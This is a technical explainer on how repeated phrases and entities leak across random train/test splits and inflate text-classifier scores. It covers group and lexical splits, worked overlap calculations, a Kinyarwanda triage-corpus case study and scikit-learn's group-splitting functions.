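# Splitting text data by repeated phrase, and how leakage inflates reported scores

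## How a repeated phrase lets a classifier score well without learning the task

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list: spam or not spam, a favourable or an unfavourable review, the commodity code for a line on a purchase order. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled. To estimate how often a classifier will be right on unlabelled text, its builders usually keep some of the labelled examples out of training and count the mistakes it makes on them.

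Researchers normally split the data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. They use the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train or which of several models to keep. They use the test set only once, at the end, to get the score they report. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explain that the validation and test sets are kept separate because the best of many variants has often won partly by luck, so its validation score tends to be too high.

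The test score is the classifier's average error on the test examples, used to estimate generalisation error, the average error it would make on future cases. If the test examples are random draws from the same source as the future cases, the estimate may be too high or too low on any one test set, but it is right on average. The Edinburgh notes call the same-source condition "a big assumption, which is usually wrong", because the world changes after the data collection stops. Repeated phrases can break the assumption even without such changes, and they nearly always make the classifier look better than it is.

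A repeated item is a phrase, a name or a whole text that occurs in more than one example of a dataset. A random split assigns each example to training or test independently, so examples that share an item usually end up in both sets. If those examples all have the same label, a classifier can get the test ones right by associating the item with that label. A group split avoids this by putting all the examples that share an item in the same set.

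### A dataset with nothing to learn

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 sentences, ten different ones about each of 200 invented companies. One coin toss per company decides whether all ten of its sentences get label A or label B. The toss doesn't depend on the wording of the sentences, so there is no task to learn, and no classifier can beat chance on a company that was absent from its training data.

A classifier as crude as a lookup table can still get a near-perfect score. During training, it stores each company name with its label. At test time, it finds the name in the sentence and returns the stored label, or picks A or B at random if the name isn't in the table.

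If a random split puts 20% of the sentences in the test set, each company has, on average, eight sentences in training and two in test. A company is missing from the table only if all ten of its sentences land in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. So the table gets practically all of the 400 or so test sentences right. Splitting the same data by group instead puts 160 companies in training and the other 40 in test. The table has no entry for any of those 40, so every answer is a random guess and the score is about 50%.

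Inflation is the first score minus the second, here about 50 percentage points. The two cases use the same classifier and sentences, and differ only in the rule for dividing the sentences.

A trained text classifier can end up working much like a lookup table. In this dataset, only the company name predicts the label across sentences, so a learning algorithm that reduces its training error will tend to tie names to labels. *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, similarly warns that when medical data has several samples per patient, a flexible enough model may learn the peculiarities of each person and then fail on new people. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) calls the effect "lexical memorization" when the item tied to the label is a single word in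 a fixed position.

Most real datasets do contain something to learn, which makes the problem harder to notice. A second dataset might have the same structure, but with wording that lets a careful reader identify the label 85% of the time. A classifier that uses the wording and ignores the names scores 85% under either split. The lookup table still scores about 100% under the random split and 50% under the group split, so someone who compared the two on a random split would pick the table.

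This works only when sentences that share a phrase tend to share a label. If a company's ten sentences were a mix of As and Bs, the table could at best return the more common label, and it would gain less from doing so if the mix were more even.

### How often a phrase falls on both sides

The chance of an overlap is easy to work out. Let t be the test share, the probability that any one row goes to the test set. Pick a row that has landed there, and suppose its phrase occurs in k other rows. The phrase is absent from training only if every one of those k rows has gone to the test set too. The split assigns rows independently, so the probability of that is t multiplied by itself k times, or t^k. The chance that the phrase is also in training is therefore

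1 − t^k

The lookup table is right whenever the phrase is in training, and right half the time when it is not. On a task with two equally common labels, its expected accuracy is 1 − t^k/2. With t = 0.2, the figures are:

| Other rows with the same phrase (k) | Chance that the phrase is also in training | Expected accuracy of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 96% | 98% |
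| 4 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 9 | over 99.9999% | practically 100% |

The second copy of a phrase causes most of the inflation in the score. A dataset in which every phrase occurs just twice hardly looks repetitive, but a lookup table can already score 90% on it, even when a coin flip decided each phrase's label.

The 80% in the second row is higher than the share of pairs that straddle the split because pairs wholly in training contribute no test rows. With t = 0.2, both members of a pair land in training 64% of the time, both land in test 4% of the time, and one lands on each side 32% of the time. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, calls these "in-train", "in-test" and "cross-set" duplicates. On average, 100 pairs produce 40 test rows, 32 from cross-set pairs and 8 from in-test pairs, so 80% of test rows have their duplicate in training.

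If there is also a validation set, t should be the share of rows outside training, since the model doesn't learn directly from validation rows. Software often fixes the exact size of the test set instead of drawing for each row, but this changes very little. For the 2,000 sentences, if one row is in the test set, the chance that a given second row is there too is 399/1,999 instead of 0.2. Phrases in a real dataset differ in how often they occur, so the expected share of test rows with a seen item, meaning one that also occurs in the training data, is the average of 1 − t^k over all the rows, where a row whose phrase occurs only once contributes zero. If half the rows contain phrases that occur once and the other half contain phrases that occur twice, then with t = 0.2, the expected share of test rows is 40% with a seen item and 60% with a novel one.

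A smaller test set makes the overlap worse. At t = 0.1, a single other copy is in the training set 90% of the time. Ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data takes a turn as the test set, has the same problem if it assigns rows at random. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the leakage. The tutorial *Evaluating a Text Classifier* warns that ordinary stratification, which gives each part the same proportion of every label, leaves this kind of leakage in place.

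### Why deleting duplicate rows is not enough

Removing duplicates before splitting would not lower the lookup table's score of about 100%, because all 2,000 sentences in the company dataset are already different. The precaution is still sound, and Google's *Datasets*, part of its machine-learning course, lists having no examples in common with the training set as one criterion for a good test set.

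This also happens in practice. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a corpus for a classifier meant to sort patients' messages by urgency in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. In 446 rows, the core is the same sentence about having a fever and a rash all over the body. A generator added different greetings, time expressions and closing lines around it. All 446 rows are labeled URGENT because the label belongs to the core sentence. A check for identical rows finds nothing to remove because each row is worded differently, but Bayizere counts them all as a single observation. A random split would put some of these rows in the training set and others in the test set.

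Looser matching catches some of the near-duplicates that exact matching misses. These are texts that differ only in small details such as punctuation, a number or word order. Allamanis points out that two copies of a source code file may differ only in their comments or white space. Removing near-duplicates would probably reduce the number of rows from the 446. It would do little for the company sentences, which may share two words out of fifteen, because the leak there is the name, and comparing whole rows is a poor way to find it.

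### Memorisation, leakage and overfitting

People often use these three words for the same complaint, but they refer to different things.

A model memorises when it predicts the label from the identity of an item it met in training, without using whatever the task is meant to test. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) describes the extreme form of memorising as an exact-match lookup table, and generalising as the ability to cope with departures from that table. Relying on a phrase does not have to be memorisation. The meaning of "fever and a rash all over" is a reason to treat a message as urgent, and a classifier that has learned that meaning should also manage "a high temperature and spots everywhere", while one that has only stored the string will not. Both give the right answer when the original phrase appears again, so a test full of phrases seen in training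 cannot distinguish them.

Memorisation need not be a disadvantage in real use, as Elangovan and colleagues point out. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, works with purchase records, where text repeats because organisations buy the same things again. A classifier that has memorised the correct code for a pack of batteries from last month's order will also classify next month's order correctly.

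Leakage is a flaw in evaluation in which information about the test examples reaches the model during training or tuning, so that the test score overstates performance on new cases. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it in terms of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available", but the hard part is deciding what is legitimate. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists duplicate rows and dependence between training and test samples as separate types of leakage, and a phrase that recurs in different sentences is a form of dependence. The paper gives a usable test of legitimacy, which is that such dependence counts as leakage unless the claim is about cases that depend on the training data in the same way. Its example is a histopathology study that had images from the same patients on both sides of the split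 but claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, which the test did not measure.

Whether the 100% score is misleading depends on which companies the classifier will be used on. If it will only ever be used on these 200, and their labels never change, the lookup table will be right almost every time and 100% is a fair score. On other companies, its accuracy will be 50%. Allamanis makes the same distinction for tools that work on program code. Programmers paste in copied code instead of retyping it, so a tool that suggests the next word as they type should be tested without copied files. Deliberately obscured programs are often full of copied libraries, so a tool for making sense of them should be tested with duplicates included.

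Overfitting is an older and more familiar worry than leakage. Google's *Overfitting* describes it as matching the training set so closely that the model fails on new data. Usually, error keeps falling on the training set while it stalls or rises on the validation set. The concept's boundaries are unclear. The Edinburgh notes quote a textbook definition, under which a model overfits if some alternative does worse on the training data but better in general, and object that almost every model ever fitted would qualify. Kapoor and Narayanan list testing on the training data as a type of leakage but also call it a textbook example of overfitting.

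Under a group split, the lookup table scores 100% on its training data and 50% on the test data, so the overfitting is easy to see. Under a random split, it scores about 100% on the training, validation and test data. The validation set leaks in the same way as the test set, so there is no gap in scores to reveal the overfitting. Tuning then makes the problem worse. A developer choosing between a large model that can store 200 names and a small one that cannot will keep the large one, because it scores higher on the validation set.

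The two main remedies are splitting by group and masking. Splitting by group puts all examples that share a phrase in either the training set or the test set, so a label memorized for that phrase in training doesn't help at test time. Masking replaces the phrase with a neutral token or a type label such as PERSON in both training and test data, so the model can't memorize the phrase.

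## Choosing what to hold out

Splitting by group requires choosing which repeated item defines the groups. A patient's message has a phrase about symptoms, a writer, a date and perhaps a clinic, and any of these may recur in other messages. The rule is to hold out whatever will be new when the classifier is used. Holding out items that will already have appeared in its training data makes the test harder than the actual task.

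In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) says the split should depend on whether the labelled texts are all the texts the classifier will handle or only a sample of them. One of Anglin's examples is a set of remarks by therapists, with many from each. A classifier trained on some of a therapist's remarks can learn that person's habits of speech. If a research team will only ever study these therapists, those habits are useful information, and the team can split the data remark by remark. A team that wants to use the classifier on other therapists should keep all of each person's remarks in either the training set or the test set, because the habits won't carry over to new speakers.

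Both teams could have the same data and classifier, so examining the dataset more closely won't show which split to use. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, likewise concludes that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and that there is no single right answer.

### Which unit answers which question

| What to hold out | A case where this is right | Question the score answers |
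|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Patients will describe symptoms in words that are absent from the training data | Does the classifier cope with wording it has never met? |
| Entity, such as a person or company | A news service adds new companies to its watch list every month | Does it work on a name it knows nothing about? |
| Source document | The examples are passages from longer works, and new works will arrive | Does it work on a text when it has seen no other part of it? |
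| Author or speaker | A clinic will apply the classifier to therapists who joined later | Does it work on a stranger's way of speaking? |
| Question template | Users will ask for kinds of information that nobody has asked for yet | Can it handle a new request, as well as a new wording of an old one? |
| Supplier or website | A new customer brings its own suppliers | Does it work on a source with its own names and layout? |
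| Time period | A model trained on last year's records will label next year's | Does it keep working as the mix of cases changes? |

One dataset can call for several kinds of split. Gupta splits purchase records by item text, by supplier and by period, and leaves repeated item descriptions in place in the supplier and period splits because descriptions also repeat in real purchases.

An example may also contain two entities. *Instantiation* (2018) describes a classifier that decides whether a named individual belongs to a category, as in the pair (George Washington, President of the United States). A random split never puts the same pair on both sides, but it can put George Washington in training with one category and in the test set with another. To prevent this, the researchers removed from the training and validation data every pair that contained the individual or the category from a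 test pair. This discards a lot of training data when a category has many members, because a single test pair removes every pair with that category.

The held-out unit can't be the label itself, because every label has to appear in training. *CHiPS* (Avram and Ţurcaş, 2026) attributes Romanian texts to one of ten known authors, so it holds out source documents instead of authors. Its main corpus has 400 files from 392 works, and all the files from one work are kept together because a classifier might otherwise recognise the book rather than the writer's style. Only a few works have more than one file, so very little data is lost.

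Bayizere treats all the rows built on one symptom phrase as one observation, but notes that this reasoning doesn't work for identifying authors, because the way someone opens and closes a message is part of the evidence for who wrote it.

Question templates matter most when many differently worded questions have the same answer. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) study systems that turn English questions into SQL database queries. Their own dataset has 4,570 questions from students about university courses, but only 211 distinct queries once variables replace the course names and other specifics. That is nearly 22 questions per query. The usual split assigns questions to training or test one at a time, so the query for a test question is often already in the training data, paired with a differently worded question. The system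 then only has to choose a known query and fill in the specifics.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a system that can only produce queries it saw in training, to show how well such a system could score. It was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. They propose a "query split", in which each query and all its questions go into either the training set or the test set, so their simple system is bound to fail on it completely.

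The usual split, by question, is enough if a dataset covers everything users might want to know, because it measures whether the system copes with different ways of asking. It doesn't measure whether a system trained on "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" can find the courses Professor Smith teaches on Fridays. A university that expects such combinations needs the query split.

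Sometimes two units both matter, but the data can't be split by both. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) evaluates an AI agent that moves databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, using 1,833 pairs of source and target. Test pairs could share either their PostgreSQL target or a family of documentation pages with the training data. Grouping by both left no useful split, because it linked 1,754 pairs, or 96% of the data, into one group. A pair can share its target with a second pair and its documentation family with a third, which links all three.

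The researchers grouped by target alone, which gave 664 groups, the largest with 51 pairs. In their original split, 72% of the test pairs had a target that also occurred in training, and in the new split none did. However, 88 of the 113 documentation families in the new test set also occur in training. Grouping by target was still sensible, because the target is the reference answer, while sharing a documentation page only makes two pairs similar in topic. The researchers also published the remaining overlap, so readers who care about new topics know that this score doesn't measure performance on them.

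### A holdout that kept out the wrong item

Before the Kinyarwanda corpus, Bayizere had generated a first KinyaMed corpus of one million rows in four languages from 184 phrases. The project split it in two ways, once by phrase and once by a unit called a "family", and presented the two splits as different levels of difficulty. Bayizere's paper doesn't define a family. The file that recorded the family split contained these figures:

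| Check on the family split | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluation rows with the same full text as a training row | 0 |
| Families with rows on both sides | 0 |
| Evaluation rows whose phrase also occurs in training | 114,321 of 114,321 |

All three results can be true together. Suppose the phrase "fever and a rash all over" belongs to two families, one in training and the other in the evaluation set. The family check finds nothing because no family is on both sides, and the text check finds nothing because the wording around the phrase varies from row to row. But the phrase itself is on both sides, and in this corpus it predicted the label.

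The file recorded 50 overlapping phrases, so a lookup table with 50 entries could have labelled the whole evaluation set using nothing else in the rows. A high score would have been a fair measure only for a clinic whose patients used only those 50 phrases. The project wanted to serve patients who describe their symptoms in their own words, and the split did not test performance on them.

The pipeline's first commit already contained the figure that showed the problem. According to Bayizere, people looked only at the two zeros. Both were correct, but they were for rows and families, and nobody had asked which item a classifier could use to get the answer.

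Holding out families works on the second corpus, which has only one language and assigns each phrase to exactly one family. Removing a family from training therefore also removes its phrases, so the splits by phrase and by family are equally strict and differ only in how much data they hold out. A unit that fails on one version of a dataset can be adequate on the next, or the reverse, so the overlap needs to be counted again whenever the data changes. Phrases nested inside longer phrases need separate handling when the groups are formed.

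### How strict the split should be

A split can also hold out too much. Researchers have debated this mainly for hypernymy classifiers, which take two terms and decide whether the second is a hypernym of the first, meaning a more general word for the same kind of thing. For example, "bird" is a hypernym of "parrot", and "actor" of "Tom Cruise".

A classifier trained to judge whether the first word in a pair is a kind of the second is prone to the lexical memorisation that Levy and colleagues described. If the training data has (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled "yes", the classifier may learn to answer "yes" to any pair that ends in "animal". Levy and colleagues' remedy was a lexical split, in which no word in the test set occurs anywhere in the training set.

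Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, tested their classifier, HypeNET, on both kinds of split. HypeNET uses word vectors, lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which each term occurs, and paths, the grammatical links between the two terms in sentences that contain both, such as "X is a Y". They report F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the true pairs and raises few false alarms.

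| Method | F1, random split | F1, disjoint vocabularies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNET, paths and word vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 | 0.201 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.101 |
| Best trained classifier on word vectors only | 0.746 | 0.637 | 0.109 |
| Simple classifier on exact paths | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.033 |
| SLQS, a formula with no training on labelled pairs | 0.589 | 0.464 | 0.125 |

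Shwartz and colleagues dispute that the lower score is the true one. They argue that classifiers are usually applied to new pairs in which one or both terms have already appeared in other training pairs. For example, the training data for a system that answers questions about actors will almost certainly include the word "actor". The classifier can then legitimately use the fact that a term is often a hypernym, but a test with disjoint vocabularies prevents this.

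They also attribute HypeNET's drop to over-generalisation rather than memorisation. They inspected the paths the model had learned and found specific ones under the random split, such as "X is Y published" for magazines and "X is Y produced" for films. Under the lexical split, the model learned only the general "X is Y" for these relations. That path is unreliable because it also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem", where "problem" is not a hypernym of "chocolate".

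The inspection makes over-generalisation a plausible cause, but Shwartz and colleagues' scores suggest that memorisation is another. Adding word vectors to the paths raises F1 by 0.140 under the random split but by only 0.040 when the vocabularies are disjoint, as we would expect if the vectors mostly let the model store facts about individual words. Shwartz and colleagues call such a fact a "prior probability" and count it as an advantage, which it may well be, but the model is still memorising when it predicts the label from a word's identity.

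A lexical split also has to discard every pair with one term on each side of the split, which cut the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335. The test pairs were probably harder too, since the score for SLQS fell by 0.125 even though it uses labelled pairs only to tune a couple of settings and has almost no opportunity to memorise words. So the drop of 0.201 combines the effects of memorisation, less training data, different test pairs and perhaps over-generalisation, and we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

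The argument about real use is stronger, but it depends on how often both terms will be new. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that this is uncommon and give no count. The share can decide which classifier is better. Take the companies with coin-toss labels, in the version where a careful reader can get 85% from the wording. The lookup table is right every time on a company it knows and half the time on a new one. If a share *s* of future sentences concerns new companies, its expected accuracy is

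(1 − *s*) × 100% + *s* × 50%

The table scores above 85% as long as *s* is below 30%. If one sentence in ten has a new company, the table scores 95% and is the better choice, provided the old labels never change. If half the sentences do, it scores 75% and the model that uses the wording is better. A single score from either split would not show that the better choice depends on *s*.

The best reply to Shwartz and colleagues is therefore to report both scores, as they did, and to say which use each describes. HypeNET's 0.901 estimates performance on new pairs whose terms may already have occurred in training, and its 0.700 estimates performance on pairs in which both terms are new. *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset that rates how far one concept is a type of another, provides both a random and a lexical split and explains the argument for each.

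Having both scores also helps in comparing models. In *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018), one model's performance dropped 11.5% from the random to the lexical split, while most versions of a model that also uses dictionary-style definitions of the terms changed by only 2–3%. The random split alone wouldn't have shown this difference, which is a good reason for someone who expects many new words to prefer the second model.

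Some useful splits fall between the two extremes. *RankAlign* (2025), a paper on training language models, tests its method on hypernymy with three splits. The first is random. The second holds out only hypernyms, reserving ten of the dataset's 44, including "vehicle" and "musical instrument", for the test set. The third allows no overlap between training and test data in either hypernyms or hyponyms. The second split suits a shop that will add new categories to its catalogue but already knows most of its products. It also kept about 1,000 test pairs, compared with 419 for the third.

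Reporting two scores means training two models, one for each split, because one split's test rows are often in the other's training set. In the first KinyaMed corpus, 89.2% of the rows in the family evaluation set appeared word for word in the training data of the phrase split.

### A procedure for choosing the unit

1. Describe a typical future case in a sentence or two, and mark the parts that the labelled data can't have contained. "A message from a new patient, in their own words, at a clinic we already serve" points to the phrase and the writer, and not to the clinic.

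2. List every item that recurs in the data. For each one, predict every row's label from the most common label among the other rows with the same item. If this does clearly better than always guessing the commonest label, a classifier could profit from remembering that item.

3. Hold out the items that will be new in use and that predict the label. Do the same for the validation set. Shwartz and colleagues found that when validation pairs shared terms with the training data, tuning rewarded memorisation and the model then did worse on new words. Items that will be familiar in use can stay on both sides.

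4. After splitting, count the overlap for every item on the list, including those that you didn't hold out. If two items matter and grouping by both joins nearly all the data, group by the one that gives away more of the answer and publish the overlap of the other.

5. If future cases will be a mixture, make one split for each kind, and fix the choice before seeing any scores. *Splytters* (2026) describes a software library with 31 ways of splitting a dataset and warns that so much choice makes it easy to pick a split that makes a model look worse or better. It recommends reporting a random split alongside any other, with the method, its settings and the random seeds.

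## Forming the groups and making the split

Forming the groups takes no work when a column already defines them, such as one with a single company name in every row. Free text takes more steps, and a mistake in an early step carries over to the later ones, often without an error message. The steps, in order, are to clean up a copy of the text, find the phrase in each row, link the phrases that belong together, turn linked phrases into groups, and divide the groups between training and test. Cutting long texts into passages or generating extra variants comes after the split, and the last step is to check that no phrase appears in both training and test.

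### Finding the phrase in each row

To a computer, "Fever" and "fever" are different strings, and so are two phrases that differ only in a curly apostrophe or a double space. Romanian text also varies in the letters ș and ț, which some files use with a cedilla and others with a comma underneath. Avram and Ţurcaş standardize these letters, along with quotation marks, dashes, rows of dots and runs of spaces. They leave capitals and punctuation unchanged because how a writer uses them helps to identify the writer.

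Grouping doesn't need that evidence, so it is simplest to keep the original text for the model and make a copy in lower case without punctuation for the grouping program. The stripped copy will occasionally match different words, such as "US" the country and "us" the pronoun. A wrong link does little harm because it only keeps together two rows that could have been separated, whereas a missed link can let a phrase leak across the split.

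Each row then needs its phrase. With a list of phrases to hand, a program can search every row for every phrase and keep the longest match, since a row with "fever and a rash" also contains "fever". Bayizere found three bugs at this stage of the Kinyarwanda project, and none of them raised an error:

- The program compared text in different capitalisation, so some phrases never matched.
- Some phrases have a placeholder for the patient's relation to the speaker, such as "my child". Deleting the placeholder left a double space in the middle of the sentence, and the result matched nothing.
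- Many phrases were complete sentences with a full stop. The generator removes the stop before it adds a time expression, so "I have a fever." never occurs in "I have a fever since this morning". At the time, 57 of the 100 authored phrases ended in sentence punctuation.

The full-stop bug did the most damage because it also assigned rows to a shorter phrase that matched the start of the correct one. Those rows go into the wrong group and can end up on the opposite side of the split from other rows with the same correct phrase. Rows with no phrase drop out of the overlap count, which makes the measured leakage too low.

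In natural data, many rows contain no repeated item, and each of these forms its own group. In generated data, every row comes from some phrase, so even one unmatched row should stop the program. Saving the phrase's identifier in each row during generation is safer still and makes the search unnecessary. Bayizere's corpus had no such field and failed one of the project's own quality checks for that reason.

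Sometimes the grouping key comes from outside the text. Avram and Ţurcaş take the author and title from the file name and remove any part-number suffix, so all parts of one book get the same key.

### Linking phrases that belong together

Two phrases can differ and still be too similar to put on opposite sides of the split. Bayizere links two phrases if one contains the other, or if the pieces of one appear in the other in the same order with extra text in between. "Fever and a rash" is contained in "fever and a rash all over the body", and its pieces appear in order in "fever for three days and a rash". If the short phrase is in the test set and a longer one is in the training set, an exact comparison finds no match, but the model has already been trained on all of the short phrase along with its label.

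This rule works well for phrases as long as a sentence, but short phrases create too many links. For example, "pain" is inside both "crushing chest pain" and "mild back pain", so the rule would put all three in one group, even though the two longer phrases probably have different labels. Setting a minimum length for the inner phrase avoids most such links.

Containment also misses rewording. Many symptoms in Bayizere's corpus have two versions, one for the patient and one for somebody speaking on the patient's behalf. For a fever with a rash all over the body, the patient's version is *Mfite umuriro kandi mfite uduheri ku mubiri wose*. The other version starts with the placeholder and continues *afite umuriro n'uduheri ku mubiri wose*. The Jaccard index, a common measure of similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. Counting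 the placeholder as a word, these two versions share four of ten distinct words (*umuriro*, *ku*, *mubiri* and *wose*), which gives an index of 0.40. This is below 0.85, the minimum at which Bayizere's near-duplicate check counts two phrases as duplicates.

A threshold of 0.40 would join this pair, but it would be far too loose in general. In English, "I have a rash on my arm" and "I have a pain in my arm" describe different complaints but share five of nine distinct words, which gives 0.56. Any word-overlap threshold low enough to join the Kinyarwanda pair would also join these two. Bayizere therefore concludes that no similarity rule could form the groups correctly. That is convincing for rules that compare strings, though a model that compares meanings might do better.

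When Bayizere designed the grouping, the two versions were in separate groups for 60 of the 61 symptoms that had both. (No saved script can now recompute that count.) To keep such phrases together, the splitting program now reads the authoring list, which records which phrases describe the same symptom, and links them. If the list includes a phrase that the corpus doesn't contain, the program stops, because skipping the entry would leave its companion phrases unlinked without any warning.

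Someone given the same phrases as a plain list could not have made these links from the strings, so it helps to look for such records before computing similarities. Product codes, template numbers, email threads and translation identifiers show which texts belong together. Whether to use them depends on the claim, as does the choice of unit. A clinic that expects known symptoms in new words could leave the two versions in separate groups, but one that expects new symptoms has to keep them in the same group.

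### Joining near-duplicates or deleting them

Comparing every row with every other row soon becomes too slow. Bayizere's second corpus has 330,000 rows, which make about 54 billion pairs, but only 165 phrases, which make 13,530 pairs. It is therefore better to compare phrases instead of rows wherever the phrases are known.

Approximate search can find most of the close pairs without comparing every pair. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) assembled about 617,000 web pages to train and test detectors of phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving away passwords. They represent each page as a TF-IDF vector, a list of numbers that gives most weight to terms that are frequent on that page and rare elsewhere. Locality-sensitive hashing gives similar vectors the same short code with high probability, so the program compares each page only with the few that are likely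 to be close.

*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a method for splitting biochemical data, searches a network of neighbours, moving step by step towards closer items. Search time grows roughly as n log n for n items, compared with n² for checking all pairs. The standard version of this network limits how many neighbours an item can have, so it loses links for the items with the most near-duplicates. *Refnd* avoids this by keeping a separate list of every link it finds. For a few thousand phrases, it's easier to compare all pairs exactly, which also ensures that no links are missed.

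Linking the near-duplicates that the search finds keeps them together in the split. Dalton and colleagues deleted some of them instead. Phishing sites often come from kits, which are ready-made packages of fake pages, and pages from the same kit resemble each other. The kit behind a page is usually unknown, so the researchers couldn't group pages by kit. They put the latest 30% of the pages in the test set and dropped every test page that was too similar to any training page.

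Joining would not have worked well with a split by date, because pages from a kit used both before and after the cut-off would all have to go on the same side, putting later pages in training or earlier ones in the test set. Where the dates don't matter, deletion removes many rows. As worked out earlier, if there are 100 pairs of near-duplicates and a random split puts 20% of the rows in the test set, an average of 32 pairs will have one row on each side.

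| Treatment of the pairs | Training rows | Test rows | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 160 | 40 | 32 test rows have a duplicate in training |
| Delete the test copy of each straddling pair | 160 | 8 | None |
| Delete the training copy of each straddling pair | 128 | 40 | None |
| Join each pair before splitting | 160 | 40 | None |

Deleting test rows also changes what the test measures. After a random split, only about 20% of the test rows with one near-duplicate remain, and only 0.16% of those with four. Common phrases almost disappear from the test, so the score mostly measures performance on rare ones. The date split has a similar effect, because Dalton and colleagues' test set leaves out pages that closely resemble those in training, even though a phishing filter in use will encounter old kits again.

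Deletion fits a date split, and it never creates a large group because it removes only the rows that resemble something on the other side. It can also repair an already published split. In most other cases, joining is better because it keeps all the data.

### Turning links into groups

Suppose four messages to a clinic mention these symptoms:

| Row | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| 1 | fever, cough |
| 2 | cough, headache |
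| 3 | headache, back pain |
| 4 | sprained ankle |

Each row starts as its own group. Taken one at a time, each link that connects two different groups merges them. "Cough" merges rows 1 and 2, and "headache" adds row 3. Row 4 has no links, so it stays alone. The order of the links doesn't affect the final groups. Mathematicians call these groups connected components. Two rows are in the same component if a path of links leads from one to the other.

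Rows 1 and 3 have no symptom in common, but they must stay together because row 2 shares "cough" with row 1 and "headache" with row 3. Putting row 2 on the opposite side of the split from either row would leak the symptom they share. The same holds for near-duplicates. After ten small edits to a text, the first and last versions may look unrelated even though each version is close to the one before.

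### Dividing the groups

The splitting functions in scikit-learn take a list with one group identifier per row. GroupKFold divides the data into folds, each of which takes a turn as the test set. By default, according to the code in scikit-learn's *sklearn/model_selection/_split.py*, it sorts the groups by size and gives each in turn, starting with the largest, to the fold that has the fewest rows so far. For groups of 50, 30, 20, 10 and 10 rows and two folds, it works like this:

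| Next group | Rows in fold A | Rows in fold B | Group goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 30 | 50 | 0 | B |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | B |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | A, because A comes first in a tie |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | B |
| End | 60 | 60 | |

The rule doesn't always find the best division. It splits groups of 30, 30, 20, 20 and 20 into folds of 70 and 50, although 60 and 60 is possible. It also can't balance the folds when one group is larger than a fold should be. In Bayizere's test split, a single phrase accounts for 26% of the 34,425 rows. When rows are this repetitive, keeping only a random sample of each large group loses little information. Bayizere's quality checks allow at most 50 rows per phrase.

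GroupKFold has a shuffle option, off by default, that uses a different method. The program puts the groups in random order and divides them so that each fold gets nearly the same number of groups, regardless of their sizes. With the same five groups, one fold gets three and the other gets two. Of the ten equally likely ways to choose the two, only two give 60 rows in each fold, and one gives 100 and 20. The documentation page, scikit-learn's *GroupKFold*, reverses this by stating that the folds have about the same number of rows when shuffling is on. The difference hardly matters with hundreds of small groups, but with a few large ones, shuffling is better left off.

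scikit-learn's *GroupShuffleSplit* can make a single training and test set. Its `test_size` setting is the share of groups to put in the test set, rounded up, and the default is 0.2. With these five groups, the default test set is one group, which may have anywhere from 10 of the 120 rows (8%) to 50 (42%). The average over many draws is 24 rows (20%). It's fine to try several random seeds and keep one that gives a sensible number of test rows, provided nobody has looked at a model's score yet. Test sets from repeated draws can overlap, whereas GroupKFold puts each group in the test set exactly once.

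The grouping is easy to lose by accident. GroupKFold stops with an error if the list of groups is missing, but the ordinary KFold accepts the list, ignores it and prints only a warning. So if someone replaces GroupKFold with KFold, the program still runs and the scores go up.

### When each phrase has only one label

Balancing the number of rows in each fold can leave the labels unbalanced. Suppose the group of 50 and the group of 10 in fold A are both URGENT, and the three groups in fold B are all ROUTINE. The whole dataset is half URGENT and half ROUTINE, but a model trained on fold A has no ROUTINE messages to learn from.

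This would almost never happen under a random split, because each phrase's rows would be spread over both folds. A group split puts all of a phrase's rows in one fold, which can unbalance the labels if those rows all have the same one. Here, the only way to get half URGENT and half ROUTINE in both folds is to put the groups of 50, 30 and 20 in one fold and the two groups of 10 in the other, which makes folds of 100 and 20 rows. If the folds must have 60 rows each, the best division makes one fold 83% URGENT and the other 17%.

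scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* tries to keep the label shares similar across folds without breaking up any group. The example in its documentation has 17 rows in eight groups, and every group happens to have a single label. Six rows, or 35%, have label 1. Dividing them into three folds gives:

| Fold | Groups | Rows | Rows with label 1 | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 6, 7 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
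| 1 | 1, 2, 8 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Ideally, each fold would have two rows with label 1, but that can't happen because the groups with that label have three, two and one rows. According to the documentation, a few very large groups can make stratification impossible, and the result is then close to GroupKFold's. The shuffle option here only mixes groups with about the same distribution of labels, so changing the seed may have little effect.

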